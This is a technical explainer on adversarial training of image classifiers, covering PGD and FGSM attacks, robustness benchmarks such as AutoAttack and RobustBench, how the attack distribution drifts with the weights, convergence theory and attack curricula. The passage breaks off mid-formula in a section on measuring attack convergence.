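# How the attack distribution changes during adversarial training, and what attack curricula do to it

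## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and curricula

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to resist inputs altered to fool them. Before each update of the model's weights, an algorithm alters the training images so that the current model misclassifies as many of them as possible. The model then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. Because the alterations depend on the model, the training data change as the model is updated. Some researchers also make the attacks stronger or weaker as training goes on, following a schedule they call an attack curriculum.

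### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within set limits so that a particular model gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Take a classifier $g$ that computes a score $g_k$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score, and take an image $x$ that $g$ correctly puts in class $c$. A valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $g$ at $x$ if

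$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad \|z - x\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) and sets $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attack may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction.

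The usual statement of what adversarial training tries to achieve comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[R(\theta; x, y)\bigr], \qquad R(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that images $x$ and labels $y$ come from, and $\delta$ for the change to the image, which must stay within the budget. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and $R$ is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one image. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that causes the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even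 under that change. If the whole expression is near zero, no change within the budget fools the model, whatever algorithm looks for one.

In practice, training relies on an approximate search for the inner maximum. There was no obvious reason to expect this search to work, because a deep network's loss is a very irregular function of its input. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many altered images that were far apart but had almost the same loss. They took this as evidence that no method that uses only gradients will do much better than a single search. This experimental evidence doesn't rule out rare, much worse changes that gradient methods miss.

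### One training step

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, whose sign at each pixel value tells whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

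One step of this kind would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the image. Over very small budgets it nearly is. Over larger ones the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the far side of the allowed region, and projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each. In the form that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, give it, the update is

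$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x^{(k)}} L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right).$$

$x^{(k)}$ is the altered image after $k$ steps, and $x^{(0)}$ is the original plus a small random change. $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ clips any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget and keeps the result a valid image. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed throughout.

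A full training step on CIFAR-10, with the settings that Mądry and colleagues used, goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images and labels from the training set.
2. Give each image a random starting change within the budget of 8 levels.
3. Run seven PGD steps of 2 levels each against the current weights. Seven such steps could carry a pixel value 14 levels, so the clipping matters.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original, correct labels, and take one gradient step on the weights to reduce it.
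5. Throw the altered images away. When the same photographs come round in the next pass through the data (the next epoch), the attack starts again against the weights as they are by then.

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so one weight update takes roughly eight such passes instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Much of the interest in weaker or scheduled attacks comes from wanting to reduce this computation.

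The gradient step (step 4) treats the altered images as fixed data, although the attack would have altered them differently had the weights been slightly different. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Under those conditions, moving the weights a small step against the gradient at the worst-case image lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for a real network attacked with seven steps. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend the shortcut on the grounds that the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

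### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Researchers measure it on test images because, late in training, it can fall on those while still rising on the training images (robust overfitting).

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD it had trained on, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The three attacks had the same perturbation budget and differed only in how well they searched for adversarial examples. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose limit.

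Testing a model with its training attack can badly overstate its robustness, because the model can learn to resist that attack in particular. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. *Catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden loss of this kind during training, does not show up in accuracy on unaltered images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports FGSM-trained networks that kept 80.23% clean accuracy at a budget of 12/255 but scored 0.00% under a strong independent test. An attack curriculum adds to the problem, because if the schedule weakens the training attack halfway through, accuracy under that attack rises at once with no change in the model. Accuracies from different points in training are therefore comparable only if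 they were measured with the same independent attack.

The usual outside attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the last, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients.

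AutoAttack uses a variety of attacks because a single attack can fail on a network that isn't robust. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which rounds to zero when a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1. PGD then gets stuck, and the network looks robust. One of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack avoids this with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. In the most extreme case Croce and Hein found, a CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version and 0.00% under the full ensemble; its original paper had reported 31.4%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it finds every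 adversarial example.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its default test. As of 2 April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ was 73.71%, from a model that also classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it in first place. On the same leaderboard, the Mądry model has 44.04% robust accuracy, and an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy has 0.0%.

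MeanSparse, a variant of the leading model, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second because a further attack, aimed at the operation that MeanSparse adds to the network, reduced its score to 73.10%. According to *RobustBench*, the maintainers ask for such tailored attacks so that new defences don't become over-adapted to AutoAttack. The right ceiling for these scores is below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

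Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the 98 robust models in this RobustBench category were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on such images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. This loss is one reason to start training with weak attacks. If a curriculum improves robust accuracy while clean accuracy falls, it may only have traded one for the other.

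### Training data that depend on the model

In ordinary training, every example comes from one fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The order of the examples is random, and so are the crops and flips of images, but the rule that generates the examples stays the same throughout training and does not depend on what the model learns. Most of the standard theory of machine learning assumes this.

Adversarial training breaks it. Write $A_t$ for the attack in use at training step $t$, including its budget and number of steps, and $\theta_t$ for the weights at that moment. The model trains on pairs

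$$\left(x + A_t(x, y; \theta_t),\; y\right), \qquad (x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}.$$

The distribution of these pairs is the attack distribution. The original photographs and labels still come from $\mathcal{D}$, but the perturbations added to the photographs can change during training, either because the weights $\theta_t$ changed or because someone changed the attack $A_t$. *Drift* is the resulting difference between the attack distribution at one training step or epoch and at a later one.

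An attack that greatly reduces one network's accuracy can have little effect on a network with different weights. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network both directly and with images made against other networks, at the same budget. Seven-step PGD against the network itself left 50.0% accuracy. Images made against a second copy, adversarially trained from a different random start, left 64.2%. Images made against a copy with ordinary training left 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% on unaltered images. These figures don't measure how fast attacks drift during training, because two separately trained networks differ far more than one network does from itself a step later.

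The attack distribution's dependence on the model being trained is also optional. Zhao and colleagues write the general algorithm with two models, one to attack and one to train. If the attacked model is a finished, frozen network, the attack distribution stays fixed and the method becomes ordinary training on an unusual dataset. Standard adversarial training uses the same network for both.

### Curricula and weight averaging

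Curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed under that name in 2009, means training a model on examples in a deliberate order, typically from easy to hard. An attack curriculum applies this idea to adversarial training by using a schedule or rule to change the strength or kind of attack as training proceeds. For example, it might raise the number of PGD steps from one to ten, or the budget from 2/255 to 8/255.

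A curriculum in Bengio's sense can sort a fixed set of examples once, before training starts. In an attack curriculum, the examples don't exist until the attack has run, and their difficulty depends on the model it ran against. Ten PGD steps against an untrained network produce very different training data from ten steps against a nearly finished one, even though the setting of $A_t$ is the same. A schedule therefore controls how much effort goes into the attack, and only indirectly how hard the resulting images are.

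Weight averaging comes up often alongside curricula because it smooths out what a moving training distribution does to the weights. The common version is an exponential moving average, EMA. After each training step, the procedure updates a second copy of the weights by

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \beta\bar\theta + (1-\beta)\theta,$$

with $\beta$ slightly below 1. With $\beta = 0.999$ the average reaches back over roughly the last thousand steps. Training and attacks normally go on with the current weights $\theta$, and the averaged copy $\bar\theta$ is the one that researchers test and keep. RobustBench has one pair of entries from the same paper and with the same architecture, one of which it marks as using EMA: 62.54% robust accuracy with it, 61.56% without. That is a single comparison, but averaging can evidently be worth as much as some of the gains that papers credit to a new attack schedule,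 so a fair test of a curriculum uses averaging on both sides or on neither.

### Three meanings of "stability"

Papers on adversarial training call methods stable or unstable in at least three senses, and a result about one sense is weak evidence about the others.

Often the word means only that training doesn't collapse. Catastrophic overfitting is one kind of collapse. Mądry and colleagues found another when they trained small networks against PGD. The networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

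In game-theoretic work, stability means that the alternation between attacker and learner eventually settles. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that it may not, even for a linear classifier. Suppose a feature averages $+0.1$ in class $+1$ and $-0.1$ in class $-1$, and the attack budget is $0.25$. While the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the best attack pushes each class towards the other by the full budget, so the averages become $-0.15$ and $+0.15$. A classifier retrained on these data gives the feature a negative weight. The attack then reverses direction, the averages become $+0.35$ and $-0.35$, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough features of this sort and strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the weights never converge.

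The game has an equilibrium in which the classifier ignores such features, but alternating between attacking and retraining fails to find it. The proof assumes that the learner retrains to the optimum between attacks. Real adversarial training takes one small step per batch, so the flipping may be much less severe in a deep network.

Learning theory uses "stability" in a third sense. Algorithmic stability describes how little the trained model changes if we replace one training example and retrain. It limits overfitting, because if no single example has much influence on the model, the loss on the training set can't be far below the loss on new data. But a stable training procedure can still produce a useless model. If training always collapses to a network that labels every image a cat, the procedure is perfectly stable, since replacing one image changes nothing, and no attack can change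 the network's answer either.

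## Why each weight update changes the attacks

Adversarial training computes the attacks on each batch using the current weights, so every weight update changes the attacks, even when the attack settings stay fixed. How much this matters depends largely on how far the weights move between attacks. A linear model with two features can show both extremes.

### The attack distribution and robust risk

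The attack distribution of a model with weights $\theta$, written $\mathcal{D}_\theta$, is the pushforward of the original distribution $\mathcal{D}$ through the map $T_\theta(x, y) = (x + A(x, y; \theta),\, y)$, which adds the attack's perturbation to an input and keeps its label. *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Shi and Liu) defines it for an ideal attack that always finds the highest loss within the budget. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) defines it for the PGD attack used in training and calls it the induced distribution.

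Robust risk is the average worst-case loss, which adversarial training tries to minimise. With an ideal attack it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\mathcal{D}_\theta}\bigl[L(\theta, x', y)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side has no maximum in it. It is the ordinary average loss of the model on its own attack distribution. (With PGD in place of the ideal attack, the right-hand side can be lower than the left but never higher.)

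The weights now appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. To keep the two apart, let

$$J(\theta', \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\theta'}}\bigl[L(\theta, x', y)\bigr]$$

be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on inputs attacked against weights $\theta'$. Robust risk is then $J(\theta, \theta)$. An adversarial training update changes only the second argument. As Tian and Mao point out, it is one step of ordinary gradient descent on a training set drawn from $\mathcal{D}_{\theta_t}$. Once the step is over, the weights are $\theta_{t+1}$ and the relevant distribution is $\mathcal{D}_{\theta_{t+1}}$, so the step has made its own data obsolete. (If the attack ran against a frozen model instead, the first argument would never move.)

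Shi and Liu describe an iteration with two inequalities, which in this notation are

$$J(\theta_t, \theta_{t+1}) \le J(\theta_t, \theta_t) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\theta_t, \theta_{t+1}) \le J(\theta_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}).$$

The update lowers the loss on the old attacks, and the new attack raises it again. The inequalities don't guarantee that the loss falls by more than it rises.

### A two-feature example

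Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Feature 1 is always $1.0y$, feature 2 is always $0.2y$, and the attack may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The model is linear and predicts the sign of the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2))$, which is zero when the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Training also adds a small penalty, $0.05(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, so that it selects the smallest weights with zero hinge loss.

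The best attack on a linear model moves every feature by the full budget against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = -y\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)$. If both weights are positive, the features become $0.5y$ and $-0.3y$. Feature 2 now has the opposite sign to the label, so a learner that trains to completion on these data makes $w_2$ negative. The attack on feature 2 then reverses, and the feature becomes $0.7y$. Retraining makes $w_2$ positive again, and the next attack produces the same data as in the first round.

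| Round | Features after the attack | Weights after retraining | Hinge loss under a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5y,\ -0.3y$ | $1.47,\ -0.88$ | 0.88 |
| 2 | $0.5y,\ \phantom{-}0.7y$ | $0.68,\ \phantom{-}0.95$ | 0.95 |
| 3 | $0.5y,\ -0.3y$ | $1.47,\ -0.88$ | 0.88 |

Each retraining reduces the hinge loss on the current data to zero. The next attack then moves feature 2 by 1.0, which raises the loss by $|w_2|$, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

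A better answer exists. Assume $w_1$ is positive and put the attack's formula into the score. The worst-case score, counted as positive when it is correct, is

$$0.5\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 - 0.5\,|w_2|.$$

A positive $w_2$ lowers the worst-case score by $0.3w_2$, and a negative one lowers it by $0.7|w_2|$. The robust solution therefore has $w_2 = 0$. It has $w_1 = 2$, the smallest value that brings the worst-case score to 1.

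Retraining doesn't find this solution, and it moves away even if it starts there. With $w_2 = 0$, changes to feature 2 have no effect on the loss, and the attack formula leaves the feature at $0.2y$. The learner retrains on $0.5y$ and $0.2y$, gets weights of 1.72 and 0.69, and the cycle begins. To hold the learner at the robust solution, the attack would have to shift feature 2 by exactly $-0.2y$, which makes it zero for both classes. When $w_2 = 0$, that shift gives the same loss as any other, but an attack that always uses the full budget never produces it.

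In this small example, the model still classifies every attacked input correctly, but only narrowly, with worst-case scores of 0.12 and 0.05. After adding just one extra copy of feature 2, the retrained model gets every attacked input wrong in every round, while still getting every unaltered input right. Setting both weak weights to zero would still give 100% robust accuracy.

### Cycling in linear models generally

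Balcan and colleagues prove that the sign flip happens more generally. They study a linear model trained with the hinge loss and a squared penalty on the weights. They assume that feature $i$ averages $y\mu_i$ in class $y$ and that the features are independent given the label, but the features can otherwise follow any distribution. In each round, the attack uses its full budget and the learner retrains to the optimum. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, so the attack can cancel or reverse its average. Under these assumptions, a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature either becomes zero or changes sign in the next round.

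A weight that changes sign must move by at least its own size. The theorem therefore gives a lower limit on how far the weights move per round:

$$\|w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)}\|_2^2 \;\ge \sum_{i\,:\,|\mu_i| < \varepsilon} \bigl(w_i^{(t)}\bigr)^2.$$

Training can converge only if the weights on these features shrink to zero. That can happen on some data, so the flip alone doesn't prove that training never converges. To prove that, Balcan and colleagues use a particular family of distributions, with one feature that equals the label with probability $p$ and many others whose averages are below half the budget. With enough weak features and a strong enough penalty, the learner keeps a substantial share of its weight on them in every round. The penalty contributes to this because it is smaller for many small weights than for one large one.

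The equilibrium that alternating training misses is a pair of attack and classifier in which neither side can gain by changing alone. Balcan and colleagues prove that its classifier is unique. The attack in their construction shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, like the $-0.2y$ above. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on what the attacker does with inputs whose predictions it cannot change. Balcan and colleagues note that Pinot and colleagues had earlier proved that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic attacker and a deterministic classifier when the attacker leaves those inputs alone. In standard adversarial training, the attacker perturbs them too.

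Their experiment on synthetic data had 2,000 weak features with averages of 0.01, an attack budget of 0.02, and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating between attack and retraining gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy. Their alternative, Optimal Adversarial Training, substitutes the attack's formula into the loss and minimises the result directly. It reached 70% on both measures, the best that the strong feature alone allows.

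### Why training may treat the attacked inputs as fixed

The best attack on a deep network has no formula, so it can't be substituted into the training loss. In the notation above, a weight update that holds the attacked images fixed follows the gradient of $J(\theta', \theta)$ with respect to its second argument only. The full gradient of robust risk should also include how the weights affect the attack.

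That missing part is often zero. The attack computed against $\theta$ is the worst one for $\theta$, so $J(\theta', \theta)$, as a function of $\theta'$, is highest at $\theta' = \theta$. If the function is smooth, its slope there is zero. A tiny change in the weights may change the attack, but to first order the new attack does no more damage than the old one.

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, makes this precise and covers the cases where the function isn't smooth. For a single input, let $f(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss and $S^\star(\theta)$ the set of all perturbations that reach it. If the loss is differentiable in $\theta$ and its gradient is continuous, then the rate at which $f$ changes as the weights move in direction $d$ is

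$$D_d f(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^\star(\theta)} \bigl\langle d,\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\bigr\rangle.$$

If only one perturbation maximizes the loss, this reduces to the usual shortcut of using the gradient at the attacked image as the gradient of the worst-case loss. If several perturbations tie, a direction is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every one of them.

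The standard justification for adversarial training left out this last condition. A corollary in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues' paper states that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false, because the step can raise the loss whatever the learning rate.

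Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a short counterexample in the 2023 lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*. Suppose the model has one weight $w$ and the loss is $w\delta$, with $\delta$ anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is $|w|$. At $w = 0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, so the update makes $w$ negative and the worst-case loss $|w|$ increases.

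That example starts at the minimum, where no direction could have helped. In the earlier data with two copies of feature 2, weights of 1, 0 and 0 leave room for improvement, with a worst-case hinge loss of 0.5. All perturbations of the two weak features are equally damaging because those features have zero weight. Suppose the attack returns the full-budget one that turns the features into $0.5y$, $-0.3y$ and $-0.3y$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $0.5\eta$ to the first weight and subtracts $0.3\eta$ from each of the others. Leaving the penalty aside, the larger first weight lowers the worst-case loss by $0.25\eta$, but the two new negative weights raise it by $0.42\eta$. The loss therefore rises by $0.17\eta$ for every positive $\eta$.

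Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several adversarial examples for the same input. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi then looks for the combination of their gradients that comes closest to the steepest descent. In the example, a second attack that pushes both weak features up instead of down gives $0.5y$, $0.7y$ and $0.7y$. Mixing 70% of the first gradient with 30% of the second exactly cancels the changes to the weak weights, so only the first weight grows, and the loss falls by $0.25\eta$.

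How often this matters in deep networks is unclear. Ties or near-ties seem common. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows that attacks on one image from different random starts end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. But PGD did better in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, the usual non-smooth activation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. Cevher also remarks that the lack of guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

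Adversarial training of a linear model can converge even though each weight update changes the attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. Under this theorem, the gradient at any worst-case perturbation is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A subgradient generalizes the slope to points where a convex function has a kink. A single step along a subgradient can increase the loss, but training still converges to the minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably. This argument doesn't apply to deep networks because their losses aren't convex in the weights.

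An attack that misses the maximum can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the gradient at a suboptimal attack is zero. With the hinge loss, for example, if a weak attack leaves the score above 1, the loss on the attacked input and its gradient are both zero, even if a better attack would make the model misclassify it.

### When retraining on model-dependent data converges

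Other kinds of prediction also change their own data. If a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model rates them as likely to default, the rate makes a default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when someone deploys a model, collects the resulting data, retrains to completion and repeats. They allow any rule that assigns a data distribution $\mathcal{D}_\theta$ to weights $\theta$, so the risk they study has the same form as robust risk, $J(\theta, \theta)$. They call weights performatively stable if retraining on the resulting data gives the same weights.

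Their condition for convergence has three parts. The loss must be strongly convex in the weights, with curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere. It must be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the weights or the data. And the data mustn't react too strongly to the weights:

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\theta'}) \le s\,\|\theta - \theta'\|_2, \qquad s < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

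$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. (Perdomo and colleagues write $\varepsilon$ for $s$, but here $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget.) If the weights change by one unit, the data move by at most $s$, the gradient changes by at most $\beta s$, and the minimum that retraining finds moves by at most $\beta s/\gamma$. When $\beta s/\gamma$ is below 1, each round changes the weights by less than the round before, and the weights converge to a unique stable point. If any part of the condition fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses.

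The application of this condition to the two-feature example is not in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, but the calculation is short. Let $w_2$ change from $0.001$ to $-0.001$. The attack on feature 2 reverses, and the feature moves from $-0.3y$ to $0.7y$, a distance of 1.0. The weights have moved by 0.002, so $s$ would have to be at least 500. With a still smaller change of sign it would have to be larger still, so no finite $s$ works. (The hinge loss isn't smooth either, but replacing it with a smooth loss would leave the jump in place.)

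Retraining can settle even when the condition fails. With a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the attacked value of feature 2 still jumps from $0.1y$ to $0.3y$ when $w_2$ changes sign, and $s$ is still infinite. But both values have the same sign as the label, so the learner keeps $w_2$ positive and training settles within two rounds. A cycle also requires a budget large enough to reverse the feature's sign.

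Measuring changes in the model by its predictions instead of its weights does not help either. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the predictions, which suits deep networks because very different weights can compute the same function. In the example, however, the tiny change of sign reverses the attack while barely changing the model's scores on unaltered data.

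In one respect adversarial training is easier than performative prediction in general. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point has the highest possible performative risk, so that retraining could converge to the worst available model. An ideal attack rules this out. Suppose $\theta^\star$ is stable. For any other weights $\theta$,

$$J(\theta, \theta) \;\ge\; J(\theta^\star, \theta) \;\ge\; J(\theta^\star, \theta^\star).$$

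The first inequality holds because the attack against $\theta$ is the worst one for $\theta$, and the second because $\theta^\star$ is the best response to its own attack distribution. So if retraining settles at a stable point, that model has the lowest possible robust risk. But the two-feature example has no stable point under the full-budget attack.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows with a proof that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the two-feature example, a learner that trains on equal shares of the attacked data from rounds 1 and 2 gets weights of exactly 2 and 0, the robust solution.

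### What changes in deep networks

In a linear model, the attack moves every input of a class in the same direction, because its formula contains the label and the weights but not the input. This creates a simple new pattern that the model can learn in retraining, such as a feature 2 that always equals $-0.3y$. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image, so even two photographs of cats get different perturbations. Tian and Mao found that perturbation directions spread out further during training. A weight update can reverse the perturbation of some pixels in one image without changing it for the same pixels in another, so the attack distribution probably changes more gradually than in the example.

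Training also takes small steps instead of retraining the model fully. Suppose the two-feature model starts with both weights at 0.1, the learning rate is 0.01, a new attack is computed before every step, and the penalty is ignored. Each step lowers $w_2$ by 0.003 while it is positive and raises it by 0.007 when it is negative. After about 35 steps $w_2$ reaches zero and then stays within 0.007 of it, while $w_1$ climbs steadily to about 2. The model ends up close to the robust solution, which full retraining could never reach.

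Balcan and colleagues saw the same dependence on step count in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, at a budget of 64/255. With one gradient step between attacks, alternating training did about as well as the method that substitutes the attack's formula into the loss. A second step cut the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10%, and a third step cut it by almost 20%. With five steps, alternating training had about 20% robust accuracy after ten rounds, against about 80% for the substitution method.

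Danskin's theorem explains the single-step result, which they call surprising. As long as no weight is exactly zero, the gradient on fixed attacked inputs equals the gradient of the substituted loss, so the first step after an attack is the same under both methods. The attack no longer matches the weights at the second step. Standard adversarial training of deep networks computes a new attack for every batch and takes one step on it, so it is at the favourable end of this range. But the learning rate still matters. At a learning rate of 1, the small oscillation of $w_2$ in the two-feature example grows a hundredfold, to swings of up to 0.7.

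## Curricula that change how hard the attack searches

Several attack curricula keep the perturbation budget fixed but search within it more thoroughly as training progresses, starting with a short or imprecise search and ending with a full one. Starting with easier examples is meant to produce a model that is more robust, or loses less clean accuracy, than one trained on full-strength PGD from the first batch.

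### Counting steps

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, divide training into lessons and add one PGD step per lesson. Their PGD starts at the original image and moves each pixel value by $\varepsilon/k$ in each of its $k$ steps. One step is therefore the same as FGSM, and extra steps don't let the attack move any further. Training goes like this:

1. In lesson 0, train on unaltered images. In lesson $l$, train on images attacked with $l$ steps.
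2. After each epoch, attack a set of held-out images with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $l$ steps. Count an image as correct only if the model classifies all these versions correctly.
3. When this accuracy hasn't risen for 10 epochs, go back to the best weights so far and start lesson $l+1$.
4. Stop after lesson 7 on CIFAR-10, or after lesson 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with a budget of 12/255.

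A lesson therefore ends when it stops helping, whatever accuracy the model has reached by then.

The schedule alone didn't make models more robust. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) had almost 100% accuracy under six-step and seven-step attacks after lesson 7. During lesson 9, its accuracy under the six-step attack fell below 10%. Cai and colleagues called this forgetting. Wang and Ding later found forgetting even when the attack settings never change (*Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

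The proposed remedy was *batch mixing*. In lesson $l$, each batch contains equal shares of images attacked with 0, 1, 2, ..., $l$ steps. The attacks run against the current weights, so batch mixing reuses the earlier step counts but not the earlier adversarial examples.

Cai and colleagues then tested the models with a wider set of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attacks made against other networks. An image counted as correct only if it survived all of them. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

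| Training | Attacks with 0–7 steps | Wider set of attacks | Wider set, with quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.78% | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Step-count curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 73.36% | 2.85% | 65.93% |

With batch mixing, the model was robust to the attacks it had trained on but to almost no others. The training attack may have contributed to this, because it had no random start and could reach the edge of the perturbation budget only on its last step.

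Quantization, which rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image enters the network, seemed to solve the problem. With it, the full method had 65.93% accuracy on the wider set of attacks, about 20 percentage points more than standard adversarial training. With another network, DenseNet-161, the full method had 69.27%, against 46.18% for standard adversarial training.

These figures probably overstate the robustness. The gradient of a rounding operation is zero almost everywhere, so gradient attacks get no useful direction unless they work around it. Adversarial examples still exist, because neighbouring levels are about 16/255 apart and a change of 8/255 can push almost any pixel value into a neighbouring level. The network then receives a change twice as large as the budget. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, found that the method makes gradients useless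 to the attacker without making the model robust (gradient obfuscation), and they left it out of their comparison.

### Measuring how close the attack is to a maximum

The number of steps is only a rough measure of attack strength, because the same ten steps may nearly maximise the loss on one image and fall well short on another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure each image separately with the first-order stationary condition, FOSC. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original image, $x^{(k)}$ the altered image after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at $x^{(k)}$. Then

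$$c(x^{(k)}) = \max_{\|x - x^{(0)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^{(k)},\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^{(k)} - x^{(0)},\, g\rangle.$$

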